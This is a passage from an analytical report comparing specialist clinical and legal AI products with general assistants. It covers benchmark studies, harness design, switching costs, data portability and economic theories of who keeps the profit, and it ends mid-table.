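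The dates of the tests may also matter. Vishwanath and colleagues used the general models in February 2026, but list both September 2025 and February 2026 for OpenEvidence. If OpenEvidence answered the public tests in September, its answers are five months older than the general models' answers.

Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence wrote to the journal demanding a retraction and a public apology. The company says the NYU researchers had asked to use its API in a competing in-house product, and that their paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate criticised the small sample. Outsiders cannot check the sample in full because the researchers published only examples of the clinicians' questions.

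OpenEvidence also complained that HealthBench rewards style. It said one of its answers scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Kucharski quotes this criticism but recalls that OpenEvidence had earlier advertised a perfect score on the medical licensing exam. Having used an exam result to sell its product, OpenEvidence is in a weak position to reject unfavourable results, though its point about contamination may still be correct.

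### Physicians compare answers side by side

*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared. The results came out within two weeks. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June and recruited 149 physicians to compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

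Each physician saw two answers to a question from their own specialty, in the same format and without product names. They judged which was better, or whether the two were about equal, on five measures. Feng and colleagues report the results as win differences:

win difference = share of comparisons won − share lost

On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in 40.3%. OpenEvidence's win difference against GPT-5.5 is therefore 45.0 − 14.7 = 30.3 points. A system's overall win difference is the average of its win differences against the other three systems.

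| Measure | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |

A win difference measures how often physicians preferred an answer, not how much better it was, so OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead on accuracy doesn't mean that it made 24.7% fewer mistakes. When Feng and colleagues counted only the judgements that one answer was "much better", that lead fell to 9.6 points.

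The figures in the table come from physicians who saw the text of the answers without the citations. Another group saw both, and among them OpenEvidence's lead rose to 59.3 points on source quality and 59.7 on ease of checking. Doctors normally see the citations when they use the product, so these results may be closer to ordinary use. But citations can also reveal which product an answer came from, so Feng and colleagues treated the results as secondary.

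Answer length explains much of GPT-5.5's poor result. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. In the few cases where it gave the longer one, its deficit on accuracy disappeared. OpenEvidence, however, still led by 17.2 points on accuracy when its answer was shorter.

### OpenEvidence's part in the study

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company. They fixed their statistical methods in advance, analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings.

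These precautions make it unlikely that anybody manipulated the calculation, but they don't correct for the choice of questions. Doctors had already chosen to ask OpenEvidence these questions, and the company designs its product for such requests. The same survey also included 187 questions from HealthBench, on which OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was smaller, at 14.1 points. This difference is consistent with OpenEvidence having an advantage on its own users' questions, but the two estimates are imprecise enough that the true leads could be equal.

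The low response rate is a more serious problem. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Doctors who like the company may have been more willing to respond. The survey didn't show which product wrote each answer, so these doctors could favour OpenEvidence only if they recognised its style, which regular users could do more easily than others.

Slightly more than half of the physicians had an OpenEvidence account. Across both display formats, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the rest. Its lead on source quality was almost the same in both groups, at 46.7 and 44.3 points. Familiarity may have inflated the accuracy lead, but it probably didn't create the preference for OpenEvidence's sources. With so few replies, nobody can tell how well the 71 physicians without accounts represent other doctors.

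The physicians also spent a median of only 127 seconds on each comparison. In that time, a specialist can see whether an answer omits an important drug or relies on a weak source, but can rarely look up every dose and trial result. The accuracy ratings therefore partly reflect how accurate an answer seemed.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
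| Source of the doctors' questions | NYU Langone's private version of GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of those questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12, not known to be matched to the questions by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Method of grading | Each answer scored separately, from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared side by side |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
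| Access to OpenEvidence | Typed into the website | API, June 2026 |
| Web search for the general models | On | On |

Newer general models cannot explain the reversal, since they should have made the second study harder for OpenEvidence. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The NYU study's physicians rated it highest on average, yet Feng's physicians preferred OpenEvidence to it more often than the reverse. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, and access through the API may have helped it.

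Web search was on in both studies, so the general models could look up current guidelines, which made them harder for the specialist products to beat than models working from memory. Prompting may still have disadvantaged the general models, because Feng and colleagues gave them the questions with little further instruction and acknowledge that prompts tuned to each model might have helped.

In both studies, the questions came from doctors who had chosen one of the competing systems. A clinician may ask GPT to reason through a confusing case but ask OpenEvidence which guideline applies. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU doctors' questions were short and those in Feng's study were far longer. But the 20 examples that Feng and colleagues print are each one sentence long, so length may matter less than what the doctors wanted to know.

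*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) offers separate evidence that whether a specialist product outperforms general models can depend on the type of question. On real-world clinical scenarios, OpenEvidence came first of the ten systems tested with a score of 0.447, while the best general model, Kimi K3, scored 0.345. On standardised scenarios, OpenEvidence came seventh with 0.363, behind the general model Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which scored 0.453 on these but only 0.252 on the real-world ones.

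Grading probably matters as well. Both studies used questions from HealthBench. Vishwanath's panel of AI graders, working from lists of criteria, scored OpenEvidence at least 14 points below every general model. Feng's physicians, comparing whole answers to a different sample of the questions, put it ahead. The use of AI graders doesn't seem enough to explain the difference. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models compare pairs of answers to the doctors' questions, they usually ranked OpenEvidence best, as the physicians had, even though GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. The fixed criteria, together with the changes in the products, are therefore a more likely cause.

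### A test of harmful advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) takes its cases from 100 real requests for advice that general physicians had sent to specialists, rather than from either product's users. It also includes 1,000 variants of these requests. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do. A system makes a severe error if it recommends a seriously harmful action or leaves out one that the patient badly needs.

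An update in July 2026 compared 20 general and medical models with products from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that the four clinical products made severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases, while the models did so in 8.9–24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than four-fifths of all severe errors were omissions, so an answer could be dangerous even if every sentence in it was correct.

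A prompt that encouraged complete recommendations made the general models perform better and the clinical products perform worse, probably because the products' makers had already tuned them for this kind of answer. This narrowed the gap, but the clinical products as a group still did better than the four best general models under every prompt that Wu and colleagues tried.

The comparison has a selection problem, since companies chose whether to provide an API, and UpToDate doesn't appear in these results. Several companies provided one only after Wu's team had published sample cases and the scoring method. But the team kept most of the test private, and scores on the public and private cases agreed closely, so the companies are unlikely to have won by tuning their products to the samples.

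The results are better for clinical products as a group than for any one of them, because Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four. If all four companies can reduce severe errors by about the same amount, a hospital can choose among them on price. The results support premise 2 but weaken premise 3, because each company's rivals have reached similar quality.

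A smaller product has had less clear success. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested their company's product, Doctorina, in 150 invented consultations in Polish, where the systems had to question the patient before making a diagnosis. Doctorina's main diagnosis was correct in 82.0% of cases, compared with 78.7% for Kimi K3 and 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, though its lead over Kimi K3 could be due to chance. On treatment, Claude Opus 5 scored 86.6 out of 100 and Doctorina 83.7, and in a second run Doctorina fell 8.3 points behind. Doctorina's harness therefore gave it little or no advantage over the best general models, even in a test its makers designed.

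Specialist sources may reduce invented citations more reliably than other mistakes. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, checked 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as invented. They didn't examine whether the cited articles supported the claims attributed to them. Unsupported claims are the harder problem, and a hurried doctor is less likely to notice them.

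### Legal research

Legal products' first clear advantage over general assistants was that they invented fewer citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies, both by researchers at Stanford. In one, commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries, although some vendors had advertised their products as free of such errors. In the other, general models did so at least 58% of the time. The studies used different questions, so the difference between these rates shows only roughly how much the legal sources helped. The general models also lacked the web search that assistants now have.

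By July 2025 the gap was much smaller. *VLAIR* (2025), a report from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT with three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms contributed 200 questions about American law, and Vals later discarded one as faulty. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

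ChatGPT and the three legal products all scored between 74% and 78% overall, with the legal products ahead. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the legal products' average, and it was more accurate on five of the ten question types. The legal products led because they scored an average of 6 points higher for their sources. Sources counted for 40% of the overall score, so this added 2.4 points.

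A closed legal database also had disadvantages. ChatGPT cited better sources only on questions that required very recent information, which it could find on the web. Midpage and ChatGPT each failed to find suitable documents for eight questions, but ChatGPT still answered from what it had learned in training and sometimes earned partial marks. A lawyer might prefer a refusal in such a case, because they would still have to check an answer without a source.

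Vals AI concluded that access to a legal database gives a product an advantage even when most of the database's contents are public. It also expected the gap to close as general assistants began carrying out longer searches. That now seems likely, since Claude and ChatGPT connected to CourtListener's free collection of judgments in 2026. Vals's 2025 results predate those connections, so they don't measure their effect.

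The largest legal publishers are missing from the report. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, which quotes the legal technology site LawSites. Harvey was also absent. Vals lets any vendor withdraw before the results appear, so companies with poor scores can keep them private. The three legal products in the report came from young or small companies without a publisher's library, so their lead of a few points is weak evidence of what Westlaw or Lexis would add.

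Vals's legal evaluation of November 2026 tested 23 AI models on helping members of the public with civil legal problems, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). The models met only 30–50% of the criteria for directing people to local services. An up-to-date directory of legal aid offices might improve these referrals more than a better model would, but the evaluation didn't include specialist products, so it doesn't show whether they outperform general assistants.

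An anonymous forum post, *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, reports that Harvey scored 7.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.2% on a benchmark of Singapore law. These figures are weak evidence because the post doesn't explain how the testers used Harvey or what sources it could search.

### Integration, liability and habit

Blind comparisons work well for judging an answer's sources and how well it fits the question, because graders can see both in the answer. They don't measure the value of a connection to the customer's own records. Vals gave every product the same question and allowed no follow-up, and Wu's cases already contained the relevant facts about the patient. A product that could find those facts in a hospital's records, or find a clause in a client's contracts, would have scored no higher, even though that ability may be why a customer bought it.

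The tests also don't measure who bears the consequences of a mistake. Jeff Tangney, Doximity's chief executive, told Palmer that doctors worry less about academic benchmarks than about whether a product puts them and their licences at risk. Doximity has specialists review some of its answers, and OpenEvidence now grades the strength of the evidence behind each of its answers. A hospital might pay for such checks even if a general assistant's answers were just as good. But buying a specialist product doesn't remove the user's responsibility. *Commit or Abstain?* describes how a US federal court, in October 2026, reviewed filings whose author admitted copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

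Habit can lead users to prefer one product over another whose answers are equally good. Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 101 physicians could use any tool they liked for some of the cases. OpenEvidence later advertised that it had been the most popular AI product for those cases and that nobody had chosen Doximity. Yet the two products' rates of severe error were too close to tell apart.

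Doctors can also use more than one product. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple questions, such as a drug dose, and a general model for difficult cases. If many doctors do the same, OpenEvidence can keep the simple questions even where a general model reasons better, and each company will mostly collect usage data on questions its product already handles well.

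## How long the advantage lasts

The four clinical products in Wu's test performed about equally well, so each maker could apparently do what the others did. A product can lose its lead when competitors copy it, when a new base model does for everyone what one company's harness used to do, or when customers leave for a better or cheaper product.

These threats affect different parts of a product. A rival can copy a screen layout in days but has no way to reproduce a client's files. A new model may make a page of instructions useless without affecting the security approval a client has already given the product.

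### Mandal and Sinha's five moats

In a June 2026 white paper for a Stanford centre, Mandal and Sinha ranked five features of specialist AI products by how well each feature protects the maker from competitors.

| Moat | Strength | Their reason | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows and interface | Low | Competitors can rebuild them with enough investment | Decagon, customer service |
| Harness and custom tools | Medium | Links to old systems take long engineering work, which a well-funded rival can match in time | Harvey and Legora, law |
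| Built-in compliance | Medium to high | General suppliers rarely take on the work, and a customer who switches has to validate everything again | Jump, financial advice |
| The "Brain" | High | It combines curated public data with the customer's own history, which no model saw in training | Accordance AI, tax |
| Embedded judgment | Highest | Experts' decisions are hard to write down, and the product learns from each one | None |

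Decagon's work for Chime, an American online bank, is valuable but easy to copy. Decagon turned Chime's procedures, such as replacing a lost card, into steps that an AI agent follows, and Chime reported that its support costs fell by 60%. But Decagon's competitor Sierra builds the same kind of workflow, and buyers test the vendors against each other before choosing.

Jump records financial advisers' meetings and produces the notes and audit records that American regulators expect. Mandal and Sinha say this lets it charge more than a general note-taking product. Each advisory firm configures Jump to match its own rules on supervision and record-keeping, and would have to repeat that work if it switched to another product.

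Mandal and Sinha illustrate their ranking with companies that had raised money or won large customers, but no measurement supports its order. Many of their figures come from the companies themselves. If ten start-ups built compliance features and eight failed, the two survivors would still make compliance look like a strong moat. A proper test would follow all ten, along with similar start-ups without those features, and compare how long they kept their customers and prices.

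Embedded judgment ranks highest but has the weakest support, because no company is given as an example of it. Mandal and Sinha themselves say it is very hard to codify today. Its strength also depends on each new customer's decisions adding much to what the product has already learned. Contracts and diminishing returns can prevent this.

Ranking moats on a single scale also obscures what each one protects against. Compliance approval makes existing customers slow to leave, but a rival can also get approval and win new ones. Workflows rank lowest because rivals can copy them, yet Mandal and Sinha note that a workflow built for one client helps keep that client.

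### Mike, a free imitation of Harvey and Legora

In spring 2026 Will Chen, a former lawyer at Latham & Watkins, released an open-source legal product called Mike. According to *Harvey Legora Clone?*, Chen said that Harvey and Legora had seemed surprisingly simple when he tried them, and that he rebuilt "their entire web application in two weeks" with Claude. Mike has shared project folders, reusable workflows, a table for reviewing many documents at once, and an assistant that reviews and edits documents.

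Harvey and Legora can cost hundreds of pounds per lawyer per month, according to Legal Futures' *Meet Mike, the open-source AI challenger built by a City solicitor*. Mike is free, but its users pay for the tokens it uses. In Artificial Lawyer's *Mike, the Open Source Legal AI Platform* (2026), Will Chen said that small and medium-sized firms could already use it but that it needed more work to serve large ones. He also claimed that Mike did some things better, such as editing several documents at once with tracked changes.

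Mike's early popularity is weak evidence that it can replace the originals. Within 72 hours, more than 1,000 people had marked it as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub, and developers had made over 300 copies to work on. Those numbers show curiosity about Mike, but not how many firms use it for client work or whether its answers are as good as Harvey's.

The parts that Will Chen could reproduce were mostly software. According to the installation notes for a version of Mike, users supply their own access key for a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and a CourtListener account for legal research, both of which anyone can get. Harvey's alliance with LexisNexis required LexisNexis's agreement, which Chen could not replace with code.

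Even an incomplete copy can lower the original's price. James Harrison, a former IT director of the law firm Leigh Day, said in Legal IT Insider's *Mike OSS* that Mike "doesn't kill Harvey or Legora, but it absolutely changes the negotiation".

Suppose a firm would pay up to £400 per lawyer per month for Harvey and up to £250 for Mike, which is free but costs the firm £50 to run. Mike would leave the firm £200 better off, so Harvey can charge no more than £200. If the firm needs LexisNexis's content and would pay only £100 for a product without it, Mike would leave the firm only £50 better off, and Harvey could charge up to £350. The features that a rival cannot copy determine how much more Harvey can charge than the free product costs to run.

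Mandal and Sinha cite a report that the law firm Kirkland & Ellis is investing $500 million in its own AI system, which will use the firm's client data and collective knowledge. The investment is hardly comparable with one developer's two weeks of work, but it suggests that a copy of the web application would be only a small part of what such a firm thinks it needs.

### What AI-written code cannot speed up

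AI makes it cheaper to write software but does much less to shorten the other work of connecting it to a customer's systems. Consider a link to a hospital's old records system that takes twelve months, of which four go on programming and eight on permission, security checks and trials with staff. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project still takes 8.4 months:

time = 4 / 10 + 8 = 8.4 months

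The first company to build the link therefore keeps most of its head start. That head start may be shorter if the project was slow because the old system was poorly documented. Gradient Flow's *Your Model Is Not Your Moat* describes a way to modernise such systems with AI. Engineers treat the old program as the specification and generate tests from its behaviour, then translate the code and check that the new program passes the same tests.

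A competitor could use the same method to imitate any product whose behaviour it can observe. For example, it could enter thousands of invented tax returns into a rival's calculator, record the results, and have an AI agent revise the competitor's program until its results matched. It could not imitate decisions it never sees, such as the adjustments an accountant makes for one client after a phone call, and copying the rival's prompts would not reveal them either.

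Gradient Flow makes a similar distinction about connections to data. Linking an agent to a company's 400 reports is useful but gives little protection, because others can build the same link. Knowing which five reports the best analysts use, and when, is much harder to copy. A rival can still learn this by asking the analysts, if the customer allows it.

Customers can also use AI to replace software they already have. Anthropic says that after its daily code merges grew more than tenfold, it moved to its own version control system in five months (version control software tracks changes to code). Few customers have Anthropic's engineers or its need for such a system, so this example is closer to the limit of what customers can do than to what they usually do.

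### Work that a better model replaces

In economics, two things are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. This distinction helps predict which parts of a product will stay useful when the model improves. The table gives invented accuracy figures for a product that reviews contracts.

| Part of the product | Old model, without → with the part | New model, without → with the part |
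|---|---|---|
| Splitting long contracts in two | 70% → 85% | 95% → 95% |
| Access to the client's signed contracts | 20% → 85% | 20% → 95% |

Splitting contracts substitutes for the model's ability to read long documents, so its benefit falls from 15 points to zero. Access complements the model, and its benefit rises from 65 points to 75. Workarounds and step-by-step instructions tend to be substitutes. A more capable model can do more with permissions and records of past decisions but cannot produce them itself, so these tend to be complements.

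An engineer at Anthropic describes removing workarounds for model weaknesses from a harness that builds whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared its context limit, so the harness periodically cleared the context and started a new agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost this tendency, so the engineer dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight" by then.

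With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the rule that the agent should build one feature at a time, and the agent still worked coherently for more than two hours. The engineer kept a planning agent, which turned a short request into a full specification, and a separate testing agent. Without the planning agent, the finished applications had fewer features. In a music program, the testing agent found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. On easier tasks, however, the testing agent was no longer worth its cost.

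To find out what to delete, the engineer first cut many parts at once, but then could not match the earlier results or tell which missing part was responsible. Removing one part at a time worked better.

Anthropic made a larger cut in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. One sentence telling the model to match the surrounding code replaced several strict rules about comments. But some of the deleted text, such as the instructions for reviewing and checking code, moved into skills that the model opens when it needs them.

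An earlier upgrade had changed much less. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that the visible system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. So a product maker cannot tell from one upgrade how much of its work the next one will replace.

The software company Vercel simplified d0, an agent that answers its employees' questions about company data. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports that d0 had 18 specialised tools and succeeded 80% of the time. Vercel replaced them with a single tool for running commands and used Claude Opus 4.5. The new version succeeded every time, ran 3.5 times as fast and used 37% fewer tokens. Vercel kept the files that define its business data, which the agent now reads directly. The specialised tools had substituted for the model's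 ability to explore files, whereas the definitions made that ability more useful.

Other companies routinely delete or rebuild their own code. In *Keep the model in the driver's seat*, Vasantha of Synthio Labs describes searching the company's agent code for parts to delete whenever a new model appears. Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, had rebuilt its framework four times by July 2025, according to *The harness is the car*.

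Most of these accounts come from companies describing their own products. In *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, Anthropic tells customers that maintaining a harness doesn't differentiate most products, whereas context management and domain expertise do. Anthropic has a particular interest in this conclusion because it sells a hosted harness, Claude Managed Agents.

### Whether harnesses matter less as models improve

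If most harness work makes up for abilities that models lack, the gap between good and bad harnesses should shrink with each generation of models. Published scores on programming tasks fit this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the Opus range covers fewer harnesses and combines two models, and by then teams had had more time to learn from one another's designs.

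A controlled experiment contradicts the prediction that stronger models depend less on the harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered that prediction in advance and ran five models in three harnesses on a test of general office and research tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 28 points, compared with 22 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 6 for GPT-5.5. The gap depended more on the model's family than on its ability.

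The 28 points exclude runs affected by a software fault. With those runs counted as failures, the gap for Opus was 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the difference may come from better web access rather than better organisation of the work.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol still gained from procedures its developers supplied, even though it had the information and tools to devise them itself. Adding one general procedure, called stop-and-report, to the prompt raised average scores in all four comparisons on a set of unfamiliar games and in seven of eight on mazes. It made little difference to command-line tasks and used more tokens.

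A harness part's function may matter more than the model's ability. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested every combination of five harness parts on several models, many of them small. In its main breakdown, tool use supplied 70% of the harness's value, and a planning step made results worse. This fits the distinction between complements and substitutes, because tools give a model access to things outside it. But Anthropic's planning agent helped a much stronger model, so makers have to test each part on their own tasks.

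### Responsibility for the result

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) use the term "accountability assets" for the evidence, reviews and approvals that let an organisation defend an AI system's output. They predict that these assets will stay with whoever controls them now if checking the output is expensive or responsibility for it is hard to transfer. Extracting figures from invoices can become a component that any assistant calls, because a clerk can check a total in seconds. An audit of a company's accounts is harder to hand over, because someone still has to sign it even if a more capable model prepares it.

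Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate this theory but do not measure the advantage it describes. The assets protect a product maker only if the maker holds them. For example, a legal product may store the evidence of who checked each clause, but if the law firm can export that evidence, the advantage belongs to the firm.

### When a customer switches

A customer stays with a product if moving would cost more than it would gain:

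switching cost > gain per user per month × users × months

Suppose a rival product is worth $5 more per user per month to a company with 200 users that plans 24 months ahead. Switching would gain the company $24,000 before migration costs, so it would switch if migration cost $10,000 but stay if it cost $40,000.

The current supplier can respond by cutting its price. If the migration costs $10,000, the supplier has to give back $14,000 over the two years, or about $2.92 per user per month, to keep the customer. A company that plans four years ahead would leave even if the migration cost $40,000, because saving $1,000 a month would recover that cost in 40 months.

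The next table divides the $40,000 into invented parts and estimates how import tools and AI agents might reduce each one.

| Part of the migration | Done by hand | With import tools and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Moving stored memory and records | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebuilding 40 workflows | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Security and compliance approval | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Retraining 200 users | $12,000 | $8,000 |
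| Total | $40,000 | $22,000 |

The total falls below $24,000, so the company now leaves, even though approval costs as much as before.

The workflow figures assume that an employee, at $100 an hour, needs three hours to rebuild each workflow or 45 minutes to check an agent's version. An agent can work from the customer's written procedures, as Decagon did with Chime's. Rebuilding a workflow takes longer if employees have changed it over the years without recording why. Open connectors such as the Model Context Protocol also reduce the cost.

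Compliance approval is harder to speed up, because the customer's reviewers have to vet each supplier themselves. But approval happens only once, so a bank that has approved two products can move work from one to the other without repeating the process.

### Moving an assistant's memory

Some products store what they learn about a user, such as their job, preferences and past projects. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) calls this context the "glue" that makes an assistant hard to leave. By October 2026, however, most major chatbots let users download their conversations. Google and Meta accepted chat files from other services, and Claude accepted a summary of another assistant's memory.

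The consumer tools are simple to use. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes moving saved context by copying and pasting. To import a full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude into Gemini, users download a file and upload it to Gemini, which may take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

Companies may find it harder to export their chat history. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* lists the export in ChatGPT's settings as available to free, Plus and Pro accounts and to some educational ones. An employee on a company plan may therefore have to ask the employer for the history, which probably belongs to the employer.

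A product also holds what it has inferred from a user's conversations. *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024), from the Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes moving data between services, proposes that portability rules cover what users create but not what a service infers from it. Under this proposal, a lawyer could take away 300 conversations about rejected clauses, but the product could keep the rule it had derived from them.

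That exclusion protects the old product less than it would have with earlier software, because a new product's base model can infer much the same rule from the 300 conversations. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) suggests that the two products also don't need to store data in the same format, because AI may make it easier to import data without a shared structure. The lawyer still loses anything that never appeared in the conversations, such as clauses deleted directly in the document.

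Suppliers could still block these ways of switching. Bennett School (2025) describes the market as fairly open but reports concern that companies will later assert control over personal data to keep their users. A market leader has more reason to restrict exports than a newcomer, which has few users to lose and gains from imports. Slack set a precedent when it restricted bulk copying after other products had come to depend on that access.

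### Evidence on retention

There is little direct evidence on how long customers keep LLM-based products, and companies mostly publish adoption figures. Mandal and Sinha report that about 27,000 financial advisers, roughly one in ten in the United States, adopted Jump in under two years. That is fast growth, but few of those advisers can have renewed several times.

Growth in the number of customers can hide how quickly they leave. If a product gains 1,000 customers each year and loses 40% of its existing ones, it has 1,000 customers after the first year, 1,600 after the second and 1,960 after the third. The total keeps rising towards 2,500, but the average customer stays only two and a half years. To measure retention, the maker would have to track the customers who joined in a given year and report how many were still paying at each renewal.

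The rapid turnover of base models on OpenRouter is a poor measure of how long users stay with an application, because they may stay while its maker changes the model behind it. Allcott and colleagues' Bing experiment is more relevant. It suggests that habit had kept some people with a search engine they did not prefer once they knew both. But changing a search engine takes far less work than moving a law firm's workflows, and no employer had to approve the change.

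Renewal rates understate how easily a product can lose customers who use several products at once. A hospital may renew two clinical products every year while its doctors send more and more of their questions to one of them. Because the hospital has already approved both and trained its doctors on them, switching between them takes little effort. The less-used product's renewal rate doesn't fall until the hospital checks its usage records and cancels. Some doctors, such as Rodman, already choose a product to suit each question, but one doctor's account is too little evidence to tell how common this is.

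## Who keeps the profit: product makers, model suppliers or data owners

A product maker can keep its customers for years and still earn almost nothing from them if its suppliers take most of what the customers pay. Premise 4, that the maker keeps the profit, may not hold because model developers, publishers and the companies whose software already holds the customer's records all have some power to take that profit. Competition between product makers can also pass it on to customers.

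### Teece's theory and the CT scanner

In 1986 the economist David Teece offered an explanation of why inventors often earn less from their inventions than other firms do. An invention needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff and repair services, before it can make money. If competitors can easily copy the invention, most of the profit goes to whoever controls these assets.

Hydari and Muzaffar, who apply the theory to specialist AI companies, retell its classic example. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner, but building a business from it also required manufacturing complex machines, selling them to hospitals and keeping them running. GE and Siemens were better placed to do all three, and they captured the value of the invention.

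For example, suppose ten firms can each build a scanner for $100,000. A hospital would pay $300,000 for a scanner, but only if it comes with reliable maintenance, which costs $50,000 to provide. If only one company has trained engineers, the ten manufacturers undercut each other until a scanner sells for about $100,000. The maintenance company can then charge up to $200,000 and keep $150,000 as profit. If instead a patent lets only one firm build the scanner and many companies can maintain it, the patent holder keeps the $150,000.

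Appropriability is economists' term for an inventor's ability to prevent copying. Hydari and Muzaffar consider it weak for many AI products that summarise documents or extract facts from them, because a leading model can do nearly the same with an ordinary prompt. It is stronger where the maker has private training data, its own test sets or unwritten knowledge of a field. Such a maker may keep its profit without controlling the complementary assets.

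### Data, distribution, accountability and computing power

Teece divided complementary assets into three kinds by whether the asset and the invention depend on each other. The last column gives Hydari and Muzaffar's examples from AI.

| Kind of asset | Dependence | Everyday example | Example in AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Neither depends on the other | A van that delivers a new board game | Rented computing power |
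| Specialised | The asset depends on the invention, which could use a substitute | A shop that sells cases for one model of phone | Private data about a field |
| Cospecialised | Each depends on the other | An electric car and the only chargers that fit it | An accountant's signature on an audit, and the evidence behind it |

Hydari and Muzaffar expect lasting profit to go mainly to the owners of cospecialised assets. For example, AI lets an accountant check more companies, and the accountant's signature makes the AI's work acceptable to a regulator, so neither is worth much for an audit without the other. In law, the law firm usually signs the advice, so the theory favours the firm over the maker of its software.

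This classification of data fits a publisher's collection, since a product that loses access to LexisNexis may be able to use Westlaw instead. It fits a client's own contracts less well because those contracts have no substitute, but the client decides which product makers may read them.

Distribution can be any of the three kinds. Anyone can buy search advertising, but a sales team that hospitals trust takes years to build. An assistant built into the office software that a company's staff use all day has an even stronger position, because the two products can come to depend on each other.

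Computing power is a generic asset because almost any AI product can use it, but in 2026 it was not always available. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power. The owner of a generic asset can charge well above cost while it is scarce, so Teece's three kinds of asset are not enough to predict who profits during a shortage.

### When a supplier sells the same product

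A product maker charges $20 a month for a coding assistant. For the average user it pays $12 in model fees and $2 in other costs, which leaves $6, or 30% of the price. The model's developer then launches its own assistant. Running the model costs the developer 40% of what it charges in model fees, so it can serve the same user for $6.80.

| Per user per month | Independent maker | Model developer |
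|---|---|---|
| Price | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| Model | $12.00 | $4.80 |
| Other costs | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Profit | $6.00 | $3.20 |

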